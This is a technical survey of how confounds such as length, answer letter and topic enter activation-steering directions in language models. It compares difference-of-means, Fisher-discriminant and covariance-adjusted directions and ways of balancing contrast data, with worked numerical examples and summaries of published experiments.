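# Adjusting discriminative steering directions for spurious features in language-model activations

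## Steering directions and how other features get into them

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. It adds a fixed vector, the steering direction, to the model's internal numerical states as the model generates text. This makes a concept or behaviour, such as politeness or the refusal of harmful requests, more or less present in the output. Researchers usually estimate the direction by comparing texts that show the concept with texts that do not. The comparison also picks up any other differences between the two groups, such as topic, length or answer format, so steering brings those features into the output too. Several methods adjust the direction to reduce this effect, based on different assumptions about what to remove from it and what to keep.

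### Activations and additive steering

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a vector of numbers that represents the token in its context. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used heavily in steering research, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds an update to the activation it receives, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A change to the stream at one layer therefore reaches all later layers and influences the choice of the next token.

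Many features that people can name seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. The standard test is a linear probe, a classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation h, using a learned weight vector w and a learned number b, and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. If the probe does well on texts outside its training data, activations with and without the concept lie mostly on different sides of a flat boundary. The vector w is one kind of discriminative direction, meaning any direction estimated to separate activations with the concept from those without it. Researchers disagree about how widely features correspond to directions. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) accepts that some features approximately do, but considers it almost certainly false that nearly all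 do.

Additive steering uses a direction to change activations instead of reading them. At a chosen layer it replaces h with

h + α·d

where d is the steering direction and the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. The model's weights stay as they were.

To estimate d, one needs a contrast set: two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without it. *Activation Addition*, the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), uses the smallest possible set, a single pair of prompts such as one about love and one about hate, and takes the difference between their activations at one layer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each of their pairs consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the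 letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. They recorded the activation at the letter and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

d = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻) = μ₁ − μ₀

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the two activations in a pair, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the texts with and without the behaviour, so the direction is the difference of means. During generation, the direction was added at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the direction for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to one's goals) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The direction for sycophancy hardly changed the multiple-choice answers.

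The recipe has lasted. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still adopts it as the simpler and well-supported construction. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, gave a mathematical reason for preferring it. Suppose one wants a single vector v that carries each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner, and measures closeness by the expected squared distance. Writing Δ for h⁺ − h⁻, one can split that distance into two parts:

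E‖Δ − v‖² = E‖Δ − E[Δ]‖² + ‖E[Δ] − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v equals E[Δ], the difference of means. In their tests on multiple-choice questions for seven behaviours, the difference of means beat a classifier's weight vector and two directions from principal component analysis (a method that finds the direction of greatest variance) every time. On questions about self-awareness, for instance, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 36% for the best alternative.

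However, the theorem takes the pairs as given, and Im and Li stress that the result depends on the data. Anything that separates positive from negative activations on average is part of the optimum, whether or not it belongs to the concept. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise states that, for steering in general, the choice of groups, token positions and normalisation determines the direction.

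### Confounds in the contrast set

A confound, or spurious feature, is a feature outside the intended concept that is associated with it in the contrast set. Length can be a confound if the helpful answers in a set tend to be longer than the unhelpful ones. Style can be one if polite messages come from business letters and rude ones from internet forums, because the set then also contrasts formal with colloquial English. Topic can also be a confound. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), a language model acting as judge listed the concepts it associated with one difference-of-means vector. They ranged from immune signalling and mouse models to fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The list does not show how each topic entered the vector, but it is hard to reconcile with a vector that represents only one concept.

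The prompt pairs used by Panickssery and colleagues keep much of the influence of other features out of the steering direction. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its topic, length and wording largely cancel when one prompt's activations are subtracted from the other's. Panickssery and colleagues argue that this isolates the behaviour "while canceling out other confounding variables". The answer letter cannot cancel, because the two prompts must end in different letters. They found that activations always separate by letter, while separation by behaviour appears only about a third of the way through the layers.

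Whether the letter ends up in the steering direction depends on how often each letter stands for the behaviour. If a fraction q of the pairs has the target behaviour under A, and switching from B to A shifts the activation by the same vector a on every question, the letter contributes (2q − 1)·a to the difference of means. This contribution is zero at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.6 it is a fifth of a, and the direction will push the model slightly towards A on every question, including those where A is the wrong answer.

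Some confounds are much broader than format. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) wanted separate directions for organisational values such as integrity and accountability. Most of the workplace scenarios in their data involve several values at once. An obvious contrast pairs a response that upholds all the relevant values with one that disregards them all, and sorts the pairs by value. The resulting directions for different values had cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another (the cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular). They mostly shared one component, compliance versus violation. If the value-specific components were equally long and perpendicular to the shared one and to each other, a cosine of 0.92 would make the shared component about 3.4 times as long as each of them. A direction can also include a preference for one output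 label, as Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found for a logic task in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*.

### A worked example

A model with two dimensions is enough to calculate what a confound does. Let every text have a concept c and a confound s, each either 0 or 1, and let its activation be

h = c·v_c + s·v_s + noise

with v_c = (1, 0) and v_s = (0.6, 0.8). The noise averages zero and does not depend on c or s. It may help to think of c as politeness and of s as length. In the contrast set 90% of the polite texts are long but only 10% of the impolite ones, or in symbols P(s=1|c=1) = 0.9 and P(s=1|c=0) = 0.1.

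| Text | Activation without noise | Share of its group |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and long (c=1, s=1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 90% |
| Polite and short (c=1, s=0) | (1, 0) | 10% |
| Impolite and long (c=0, s=1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 10% |
| Impolite and short (c=0, s=0) | (0, 0) | 90% |

The polite texts have the mean μ₁ = v_c + 0.9·v_s = (1.54, 0.72) and the impolite ones μ₀ = 0.1·v_s = (0.06, 0.08). The difference of means is therefore

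d = v_c + (0.9 − 0.1)·v_s = v_c + 0.8·v_s = (1.48, 0.64)

and its cosine with v_c is 1.48/√2.6, or 0.92.

The high cosine between d and the concept direction v_c does not mean that d isolates politeness. Adding d to an activation moves it by one full unit of politeness and 0.8 of a unit of length, so under this model, steering towards politeness also lengthens the text by four fifths of the change from short to long. The cosine is high partly because v_c and the confound direction v_s already have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. The cosine of d with v_s is 0.87, nearly as high as its cosine with v_c.

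The 0.8 comes from the contrast set and would fall to zero if long texts were equally common in both groups, while the 0.6 comes from the language model and stays the same whichever texts are chosen. Some overlap of this second kind is unavoidable, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions and a model may represent more concepts than that.

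Collecting more texts from the same source does not remove a confound. With n texts in each group, the error from noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The estimated coefficient on v_s also varies from sample to sample, because the share of long texts does. Its standard deviation is √(0.18/n), which is about 0.042 with 100 texts per group and 0.0042 with 10,000, but its mean stays at 0.8 rather than zero. The larger sample therefore gives a ten times more precise estimate of (1.48, 0.64), which is still the wrong direction. Panickssery and colleagues correctly say that hundreds of diverse pairs reduce the noise in the vector, but added pairs weaken a confound only if they break its association with the concept.

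In practice, fairly few pairs are enough to make the noise negligible. Braun took 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours, computed directions from random subsets, and compared them with the direction from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. This comparison can't detect confounds, since the reference direction comes from the same pairs and would contain them too.

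### Spurious features in steering experiments

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues ran an early, broad test of how well steering works on individual inputs, whereas earlier studies had mostly reported averages. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions written by a language model, with 1,000 for each persona or behaviour. They estimated a difference of means from 40% of each dataset, chose settings on 10% and tested on the other 50%. The main models were Llama 2 7B Chat, steered at layer 13, and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, steered at layer 21.

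For each test question, they measured the model's raw score, or logit, for the answer letter that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit for the other letter. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope of that line is the question's steerability. A positive slope means that steering works as intended. They call a question anti-steerable if its slope is negative, which means that steering has the opposite effect.

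Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Part of the variation depended on the answer format. Some datasets were easier to steer when the target behaviour was option A, others when it was option B, and datasets with Yes and No answers generally showed a bias towards Yes. These biases explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

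This differs from the confound in the worked example because Tan and colleagues randomised the positions, so that A and B, and Yes and No, represented the behaviour equally often in the contrast data. By the formula (2q − 1)·a, the letter should then have contributed nothing to the steering vector. But the formula assumes that the letter shifts every activation by the same vector. That assumption may fail, because the shift could differ between questions, or the later layers could respond more readily to a push towards one letter than towards the other. Tan and colleagues suspected that the vectors for the least reliable datasets encode spurious factors, but they did not establish the mechanism. Their finding suggests that balancing the counts is not enough, because a feature with no bearing on the behaviour still influenced whether steering worked on a given question.

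They also found that datasets which steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This result is consistent with confounds in the data, but equally consistent with some behaviours being harder to steer in any model. The tests covered only multiple-choice answers, and newer models have long since surpassed the two tested.

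Later work has confirmed this unreliability and complicated the explanation for it. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built contrast sets from seven types of prompt. All seven steered in the intended direction on average, but their effects varied widely across inputs and were often reversed on individual ones. No type was clearly best, yet the vectors often pointed in different directions, as one would expect if each type of prompt brought in its own features. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering does not express some traits effectively, and that transfer to a new task depends on how natural the steering is for that task.

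Braun found two properties of the contrast set that predict reliable steering, testing only Llama 2 7B Chat. One is agreement, the average cosine between the individual pair differences and d. The other is separability, the distance between the two groups along d relative to their spread. Both correlated with stronger steering and fewer anti-steerable inputs, but neither can distinguish a concept from its confound. If every polite text in the worked example were long and every impolite one short, all the pair differences would contain v_s and both measures could still be high. Estimates from separability also do not always match steering results, according to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*.

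Confounds may not be the main reason steering fails. Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that no single direction represents well. For such a behaviour, neither a cleaner contrast set nor adjusting the direction would solve the problem, because there is no good direction to find. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, too, poor vectors do not fully explain irregular steering.

### Ways of adjusting the direction

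When a steering direction includes a confound, researchers can correct it in several ways. Covariance weighting keeps the contrast set and rescales the difference of means according to how activations vary among texts with the same concept label. Other researchers balance the confound across the two groups, or compare texts with and without the concept while holding a labelled confound fixed. If the confound's own direction is known, they can subtract it. Other methods remove a whole set of directions judged to carry unrelated variation, without identifying that variation, or break the steering direction into many small learned features and discard the unwanted ones.

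A direction that separates two groups of activations well may not be a good direction to add, so researchers disagree about whether to weight by covariance or keep the plain difference of means. When a concept and a confound overlap, as v_c and v_s do, removing the confound also removes part of the concept, and estimates of this loss differ. Researchers also have to decide whether length is a confound of helpfulness or part of it, which may not be clear from the activations alone. They disagree about how to test the result too, because a steered model can give the right answer because of the wrong feature.

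## Discriminant weights or the difference of class means

The difference of means does not account for how much activations vary within each group. In the worked example, the polite and impolite groups both contain long and short texts, so a shift along the length direction v_s is weak evidence of politeness. A trained classifier gives less weight to directions in which texts with the same label vary. Its weight vector therefore looks like a steering direction with less of the confound.

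### Fisher's discriminant

Write Δμ for the difference of means μ₁ − μ₀, and Σ_W for the within-class covariance, the matrix that describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. Fisher's discriminant, a standard tool of statistics, is the direction w along which the gap between the groups is largest relative to the variation inside them. It maximises

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w)

and the solution is

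w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

Multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ_W divides its component along each principal axis of Σ_W by the variance on that axis. This gives less weight to axes on which texts with the same label vary widely. If the activations of both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score separates the groups better.

In the worked example, suppose the noise has a variance of 0.01 in each dimension. The share of long texts is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, so s has a variance of 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 within both, and

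Σ_W = 0.09·v_s v_sᵀ + 0.01·I

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is 0.10 along v_s and 0.01 perpendicular to it. Compared with the perpendicular part of Δμ, the part along v_s therefore keeps only a tenth of its weight. That part has length Δμ·v_s = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and taking away nine tenths of it leaves

w ∝ Δμ − 1.26·v_s = v_c + 0.8·v_s − 1.26·v_s = v_c − 0.46·v_s

or (0.724, −0.368). The table gives the scores of the four kinds of text, before noise, when one takes the inner product of the activation with each vector.

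| Text | Score from Δμ | Score from w |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and long | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Polite and short | 1.48 | 0.72 |
| Impolite and long | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| Impolite and short | 0 | 0 |

The difference of means misclassifies about 40% of texts when separating short polite texts from long impolite ones with a threshold halfway between the group means, while the discriminant misclassifies fewer than one in 5,000.

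The discriminant can also be the better direction to add. If v_s were perpendicular to v_c, Δμ would have a component of 0.8 along v_s, and the same calculation would give w ∝ v_c + 0.08·v_s. Steering with w would then change length by 0.08 units for each unit of politeness, compared with 0.8 for Δμ.

### Filters and patterns

In the example as it stands, v_c and v_s overlap. Adding w moves an activation by one unit of politeness and −0.46 of a unit of length, so steering towards politeness would shorten the text. The sign reverses because a long text also moves the activation partly along v_c. To judge politeness, the classifier has to cancel that part by subtracting some of v_s. Its score still rises slightly with length, by 0.14, even though adding w shortens the text. The cosine of w with v_c is 0.89, slightly below the 0.92 for the difference of means.

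Haufe and colleagues drew the general distinction between filters and patterns in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (2014). A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the measurements. A pattern describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. Steering changes activations, so it seems to need the pattern, but a classifier supplies the filter.

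One can calculate the pattern from the filter. Let y = wᵀh be the classifier's score and Σ the covariance of the activations from both groups together. Regressing each coordinate of h on y gives a slope of Cov(h_j, y)/Var(y) for coordinate j. Collected into one vector, the slopes are

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

so the pattern is proportional to Σ times the filter. To apply this to Fisher's discriminant, let π be the share of texts with the concept. The total covariance consists of the variation within the groups and the variation between them:

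Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)·Δμ Δμᵀ

Multiplying this by the discriminant gives

Σ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π)·ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ]·Δμ

The bracket is a single number, 21.9 in the example, so the pattern of Fisher's discriminant is the difference of means. The two vectors point the same way, for instance, when activations vary equally in all directions within the groups.

This derivation does not show that the difference of means is the direction of the concept. In the example, the derivation turns v_c − 0.46·v_s back into v_c + 0.8·v_s, which restores the whole confound. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) identifies the pattern with the concept's own direction, but only under the assumption that the concept varies independently of all other features in the data. That assumption holds for a balanced contrast set but not for a confounded one.

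How much this matters depends on the strength of the association. The next table repeats the calculation for different shares of long texts, with the same noise and the same overlap between v_c and v_s.

| Long texts among the polite | Long texts among the impolite | Length added per unit of politeness by Δμ | Length added per unit of politeness by the discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.58 |
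| 70% | 30% | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | −0.46 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Balancing the contrast set corrects the pattern but not the filter, which still shortens the text by more than half a unit. When 90% of the texts follow the rule, both directions are wrong, and the filter's error is smaller but has the opposite sign. When all of them follow it, length does not vary within the groups and so does not contribute to Σ_W. Both vectors then add the full confound, because covariance weighting can adjust for length only if some polite texts are short and some impolite ones are long.

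### Tests on image models

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to concept activation vectors, which are directions in an image network that point from pictures without a concept to pictures with it. Researchers usually take these directions from the weights of a linear classifier. The paper uses the pattern instead, and proves that for a yes-or-no label the pattern equals the difference of means.

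They first showed the problem in two dimensions. The concept lies along the horizontal axis, every point has noise of variance σ² in each dimension, and extra noise of variance 1 runs along a line whose angle τ they can change. Among weight vectors with the same horizontal part, the one that minimises the variance within the groups has a vertical part of size

sin τ · cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

relative to the horizontal part. For τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1 this is 0.83, which puts the classifier's direction about 40° away from the concept. The difference of means stays on the horizontal axis apart from sampling error, because the noise averages zero in both groups.

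The scale of the coordinates also affects the two vectors differently. Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by 1,000 makes the difference of means 1,000 times larger in that coordinate. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the weight on that coordinate becomes 1,000 times smaller, which keeps the scores the same. So the angle between the classifier weights and the concept depends on how the network scales its coordinates.

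Pahde and colleagues tested real networks using pictures they could produce both with and without a concept. They inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-ray images of hands, and generated artificial birds with interchangeable parts. They took the difference between the activations for the two versions of a picture as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the difference of means had a higher cosine with this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. As expected, the classifier weights separated the pictures better. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means because the true direction is also defined as a difference between activations, but a steering direction should reproduce this kind of displacement.

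Pahde and colleagues then retrained networks with a penalty for relying on the unwanted feature, using each vector to define that feature. In ResNet-18, another image network, the penalty based on the difference of means raised accuracy on skin photographs with a timestamp from 54% to 73%, but lowered accuracy on photographs without one from 84% to 76%. The best classifier-based penalty reached 60% on the photographs with a timestamp. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression did better, with 74% against 67% for the difference of means. They suggest that other useful signals may correlate with the brightness direction, which would mean that the difference of means contains a confound. They also say that classifier weights may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

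Fel and colleagues compared more than the two fixed alternatives. For a unit direction u, let R²(u) be the squared correlation between the score u·h and the concept label, and V(u) the variance of the activations along u. They looked for the direction that maximises

R²(u) · V(u)^γ

At γ = 0, only prediction matters, and the result is Fisher's discriminant. At γ = 1 with groups of equal size, the product equals (u·Δμ)²/4, which is largest when u points along the difference of means. As γ grows further, u turns towards the direction of greatest variance, even if that direction is unrelated to the concept.

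The test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds that a classifier must tell apart. In the training pictures, every land bird is in front of land and every water bird is in front of water, so a classifier can succeed by using only the background. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of a fixed vision model, DINOv2, with a penalty for relying on the background direction. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

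With Fisher's discriminant as the background direction, this accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, lower than with the weights of a logistic probe. It rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. Near γ = 1.5, accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with the difference of means for the nonlinear classifier, but no higher for the linear one. The difference of means thus lies in a broad range of directions that work about equally well. Fel and colleagues use it because it is the only one of these directions with a closed formula.

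Their explanation is that the discriminant favours coordinates along which activations barely vary, so the penalty leaves the classifier free to use the background through other coordinates. A penalty has to cover every direction the classifier might exploit, but steering does not, so a direction could fail this test and still steer acceptably. The data also suited the difference of means, because the pictures Fel and colleagues used to estimate the direction show every bird on both backgrounds, as in the balanced first row of the table above.

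### The path between the two directions in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the question on language models. Im and Li had already found that the difference of means steers better than a classifier's weight vector. Sadeghi and Becker examined the directions between such extremes by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance:

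w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

For large λ the covariance has little effect, and w_λ approaches the direction of the difference of means, Δμ. For small λ the covariance adjustment is strong. They needed a nonzero λ in any case, because Σ_W has several thousand rows and columns and they had fewer texts than that, so it has no inverse. For the same reason, as λ approaches zero, w_λ keeps only the part of Δμ in directions along which texts with the same label did not vary in the sample, which is not Fisher's discriminant. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

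A direction can appear to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. To rule this out, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effect. They measured how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predictions with and without steering. For each model and concept, they set the level to the side effect that a fixed, modest push along Δμ produced.

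Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

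In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was near λ = τ, while the best for steering was between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the difference of means. The best detector ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. For truthfulness, though, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. In Gemma, the difference of means still steered the model on truthfulness, even though it detected the concept little better than chance (60%, where chance is 50%).

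Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model and treated all values of λ within one standard error of the best as equally good. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range for steering lay further towards the difference of means than the range for detection, although the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the difference of means did not steer truthfulness at all. The difference between steering and detection was weaker for a third concept, admitting to not knowing an answer. For this concept, the detector direction steered about as well as the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma, and less well in Llama.

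It is less clear whether some covariance adjustment improves on the plain difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker chose the λ that steered most strongly on one part of the held-out data and measured its effect on another part. The next table gives that effect as a multiple of Δμ's effect. In the original sentiment runs, they estimated the directions from up to 120 words of a review but steered on prompts containing only the review's first 24 words. In the matched runs, they estimated the directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, matching mainly meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt.

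| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Llama | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 1.07 | 1.87 |

The gain for sentiment largely disappeared with matched texts. This may be because full reviews contain variation that the short prompts lack, and a moderate covariance adjustment reduced that variation's share in the direction. The high value for Gemma's truthfulness arose mainly because removing the instruction weakened the difference of means, not because the adjusted direction became stronger. Gains for truthfulness also varied with the layer. They appeared in Llama and Qwen when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it, though rotation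 allowed a larger intervention with intermediate directions.

The worked example shows how an intermediate direction could be the right one. As λ grows, w_λ moves from v_c − 0.46·v_s to v_c + 0.8·v_s and passes through v_c at λ = 0.0575, where the adjustment has removed exactly the confound. This value depends on how much v_c and v_s overlap and on their association in the contrast set. With balanced data, no finite λ gives v_c, because the difference of means is already correct.

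One also cannot find the right λ by looking for the strongest steering effect, as Sadeghi and Becker did. A geometric rule, which assumes that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the measured behaviour, predicted the shape of their steering curves with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The directions at the detector end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ, so under this rule they had to steer less. The rule applies equally to a Δμ that contains a confound. If true answers in TruthfulQA tend to share a style, adding that style could raise the likelihood of the true answers, and the increase would count as truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker estimated and tested the truthfulness directions on the same dataset, and acknowledge that this prevents them from telling a better direction from a better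 fit to the test questions. The limit on side effects would not expose the confound either, since it concerns neutral sentences and not the answers.

### Classifier weights that steered well

Classifier weights have also worked as steering directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between the system prompt, where a developer gives instructions, and the user's message. For example, one might require an answer in JSON, a data format, and the other an answer in plain English. Llama 3.1 8B usually follows the user's message when the two conflict, and the researchers tried to steer it towards the system prompt.

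They trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each of four conflicts and averaged the four weight vectors. Adding the average at layer 12 raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Incoherent answers had to be excluded because another vector had appeared to reach 27.6% at one setting, where 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. The experiment tested each conflict in both directions, and the share hardly changed in two of the eight cases.

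Averaging the probes mattered more than using a classifier. At a strength where the average reached 39.5%, the individual probes reached only 11–26%. A single probe for all conflicts together also did worse than the average. The covariance-adjusted difference of means, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ with a tiny λ, separated the outcomes best, but steering with it reached only 15.6% and produced refusals and repetition. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker that the best detector can be a poor steering direction. These results do not show that classifier weights steer better than the plain difference of means, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues used the plain difference only as a probe.

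A confound may explain why the average did so well. The model followed the system prompt more often in some conflicts than in others. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which side had which instruction predicted the outcome with 80% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two outcomes). A direction for "follows the system prompt" computed from all conflicts together can therefore include features of the conflicts in which the model tends to do so, such as JSON. A probe trained on one conflict cannot use the type of conflict to predict the outcome, since it is the same for every text.

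Averaging also weakens what is specific to each conflict. Suppose every probe has a shared part and a part specific to its conflict that is twice as long, with all parts perpendicular to one another. Each probe then has a cosine of 0.45 with the shared part, and the average of four has a cosine of 0.71. Balp-Straffon and colleagues give another reason why the pooled probe was weak. Its direction was close to the average, but the conflicts that displace activations most dominated its weights, and it steered the remaining cases inefficiently.

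In the worked example, the choice between filter and pattern makes no difference once length, the confound, is held fixed. Within the long texts alone, or the short ones alone, the difference of means is v_c, and because the noise is the same in all directions, Fisher's discriminant is v_c too. Real activations contain many other sources of variation, so the two would still differ in a language model, but perhaps by less than they do on pooled data.

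### What would settle the choice

None of these experiments varies the type of vector and the treatment of the confound separately. A decisive experiment would take a contrast set with a labelled confound and compute both the difference of means and the classifier weights in two ways, from the pooled texts and as an average over groups with the same value of the confound. For the instruction conflicts, this would mean testing the plain difference of means, once pooled and once averaged over conflicts, alongside the vectors that Balp-Straffon and colleagues already tested. If the averaged difference of means matched or exceeded the 53.0%, the classifier would have contributed little to their vector's success.

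The experiment would have to compare all the directions under the same limit on side effects and include several values of λ between the extremes. The test texts should differ from those used for estimation, and the confound should be equally common with and without the concept. Most importantly, the experiment would have to measure the concept and the confound separately in the steered model's output. Based on the worked example for politeness and length, the pooled difference of means should lengthen the replies, and the pooled discriminant should shorten them. If the concept and the confound hardly overlap in the model, the discriminant should instead leave length almost unchanged, and it would be the better starting direction when the contrast set can't be balanced.

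Repeating the comparison with different degrees of association between the concept and the confound would show at what point the better vector changes. On balanced data, the argument from patterns implies that the difference of means is better, and the experiments on image models support this. On confounded data, theory alone does not show which vector is better, because that depends on how much the concept and the confound overlap inside the model. A researcher with labels for the confound can estimate that overlap, but can also use the labels to balance the contrast set.

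## Balancing the contrast data or conditioning on a labelled confound

Balancing changes the contrast set before anyone computes a direction from it. If long texts make up a share p₁ of the polite group and p₀ of the impolite group, the difference of means in the worked example is

d = v_c + (p₁ − p₀)·v_s

When the shares are equal, the second term vanishes and d is v_c, however much v_c and v_s overlap. This method doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix, choosing a λ, or correcting the finished direction, which always risks removing part of the concept. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, state the general principle that if the two groups differ only in the concept, the difference of means isolates its direction. Such groups of texts are difficult to find or write.

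### Matched pairs and counterbalanced labels

A matched pair is two texts that differ only in the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs from a template with 100 different subjects, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Subtracting one text's activations from the other's cancels the subject, the syntax and any other shared feature, even one that nobody thought to label. It does not cancel the words "happy" and "sad" or anything that always accompanies them. For the concept of depth, one sentence of each pair ends in "far away" and the other in "nearby", so one side is always a word longer, and averaging over 100 subjects does not remove that difference.

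A single template can also tie the direction to one sentence form. Suppose the shift from sad to happy is v_c + u, where u depends on the form of the sentence. With one template, all of u stays in the direction, but with many forms the different values of u partly cancel. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a language-model agent that builds directions for interpreting activations. The agent is instructed to use 25 pairs in varied sentence forms, with the two sentences of a pair identical apart from the word that carries the concept.

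Some features, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, have to differ within a pair. Counterbalancing cancels the letter's contribution by having each letter stand for the behaviour in half of the pairs. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) does the same with the labels 0 and 1 on groups of example sentences, swapping them in half of the runs so that the model's response to the digits themselves cancels. Counterbalancing removes only the average effect of a label, which may be why answer format still influenced steering in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

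In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) matched prompts rather than answers. Their full prompt contains an instruction (such as to answer with a sentence about dogs), three example exchanges, and a final question with a half-finished answer. The control prompt keeps only the final question and half-finished answer. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences between the two prompts, which cancels the topic of the question and the wording of the unfinished answer.

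The next table gives the share of test answers that showed the target behaviour and remained readable, averaged over four kinds of steering task.

| Model | No subtraction | Ordinary negative examples | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

These are the best scores over many layers and strengths, so a single setting chosen in advance would probably score lower. The matching is also incomplete because the control prompt is shorter and contains no instruction, which leaves the general effect of having received an instruction in the direction. A control with an unrelated instruction and unrelated examples would cancel more of this effect.

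### What subtraction does to the shared mean

Activations at a given layer do not centre on zero. They share a large common mean b, which the worked example left out. On the forum LessWrong, ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, distinguished three things that subtraction can do:

- Subtracting the mean activation of general text removes b. This is mean-centring.
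- Subtracting the mean of mixed stories from the mean of sports stories removes b and also whatever stories have in common.
- Subtracting "hate" from "love" removes b but adds a push away from hate, unless hate is exactly the opposite direction to love.

Contrasting polite texts with rude ones gives a direction that increases politeness and reduces rudeness, while contrasting them with neutral texts gives a direction for politeness alone.

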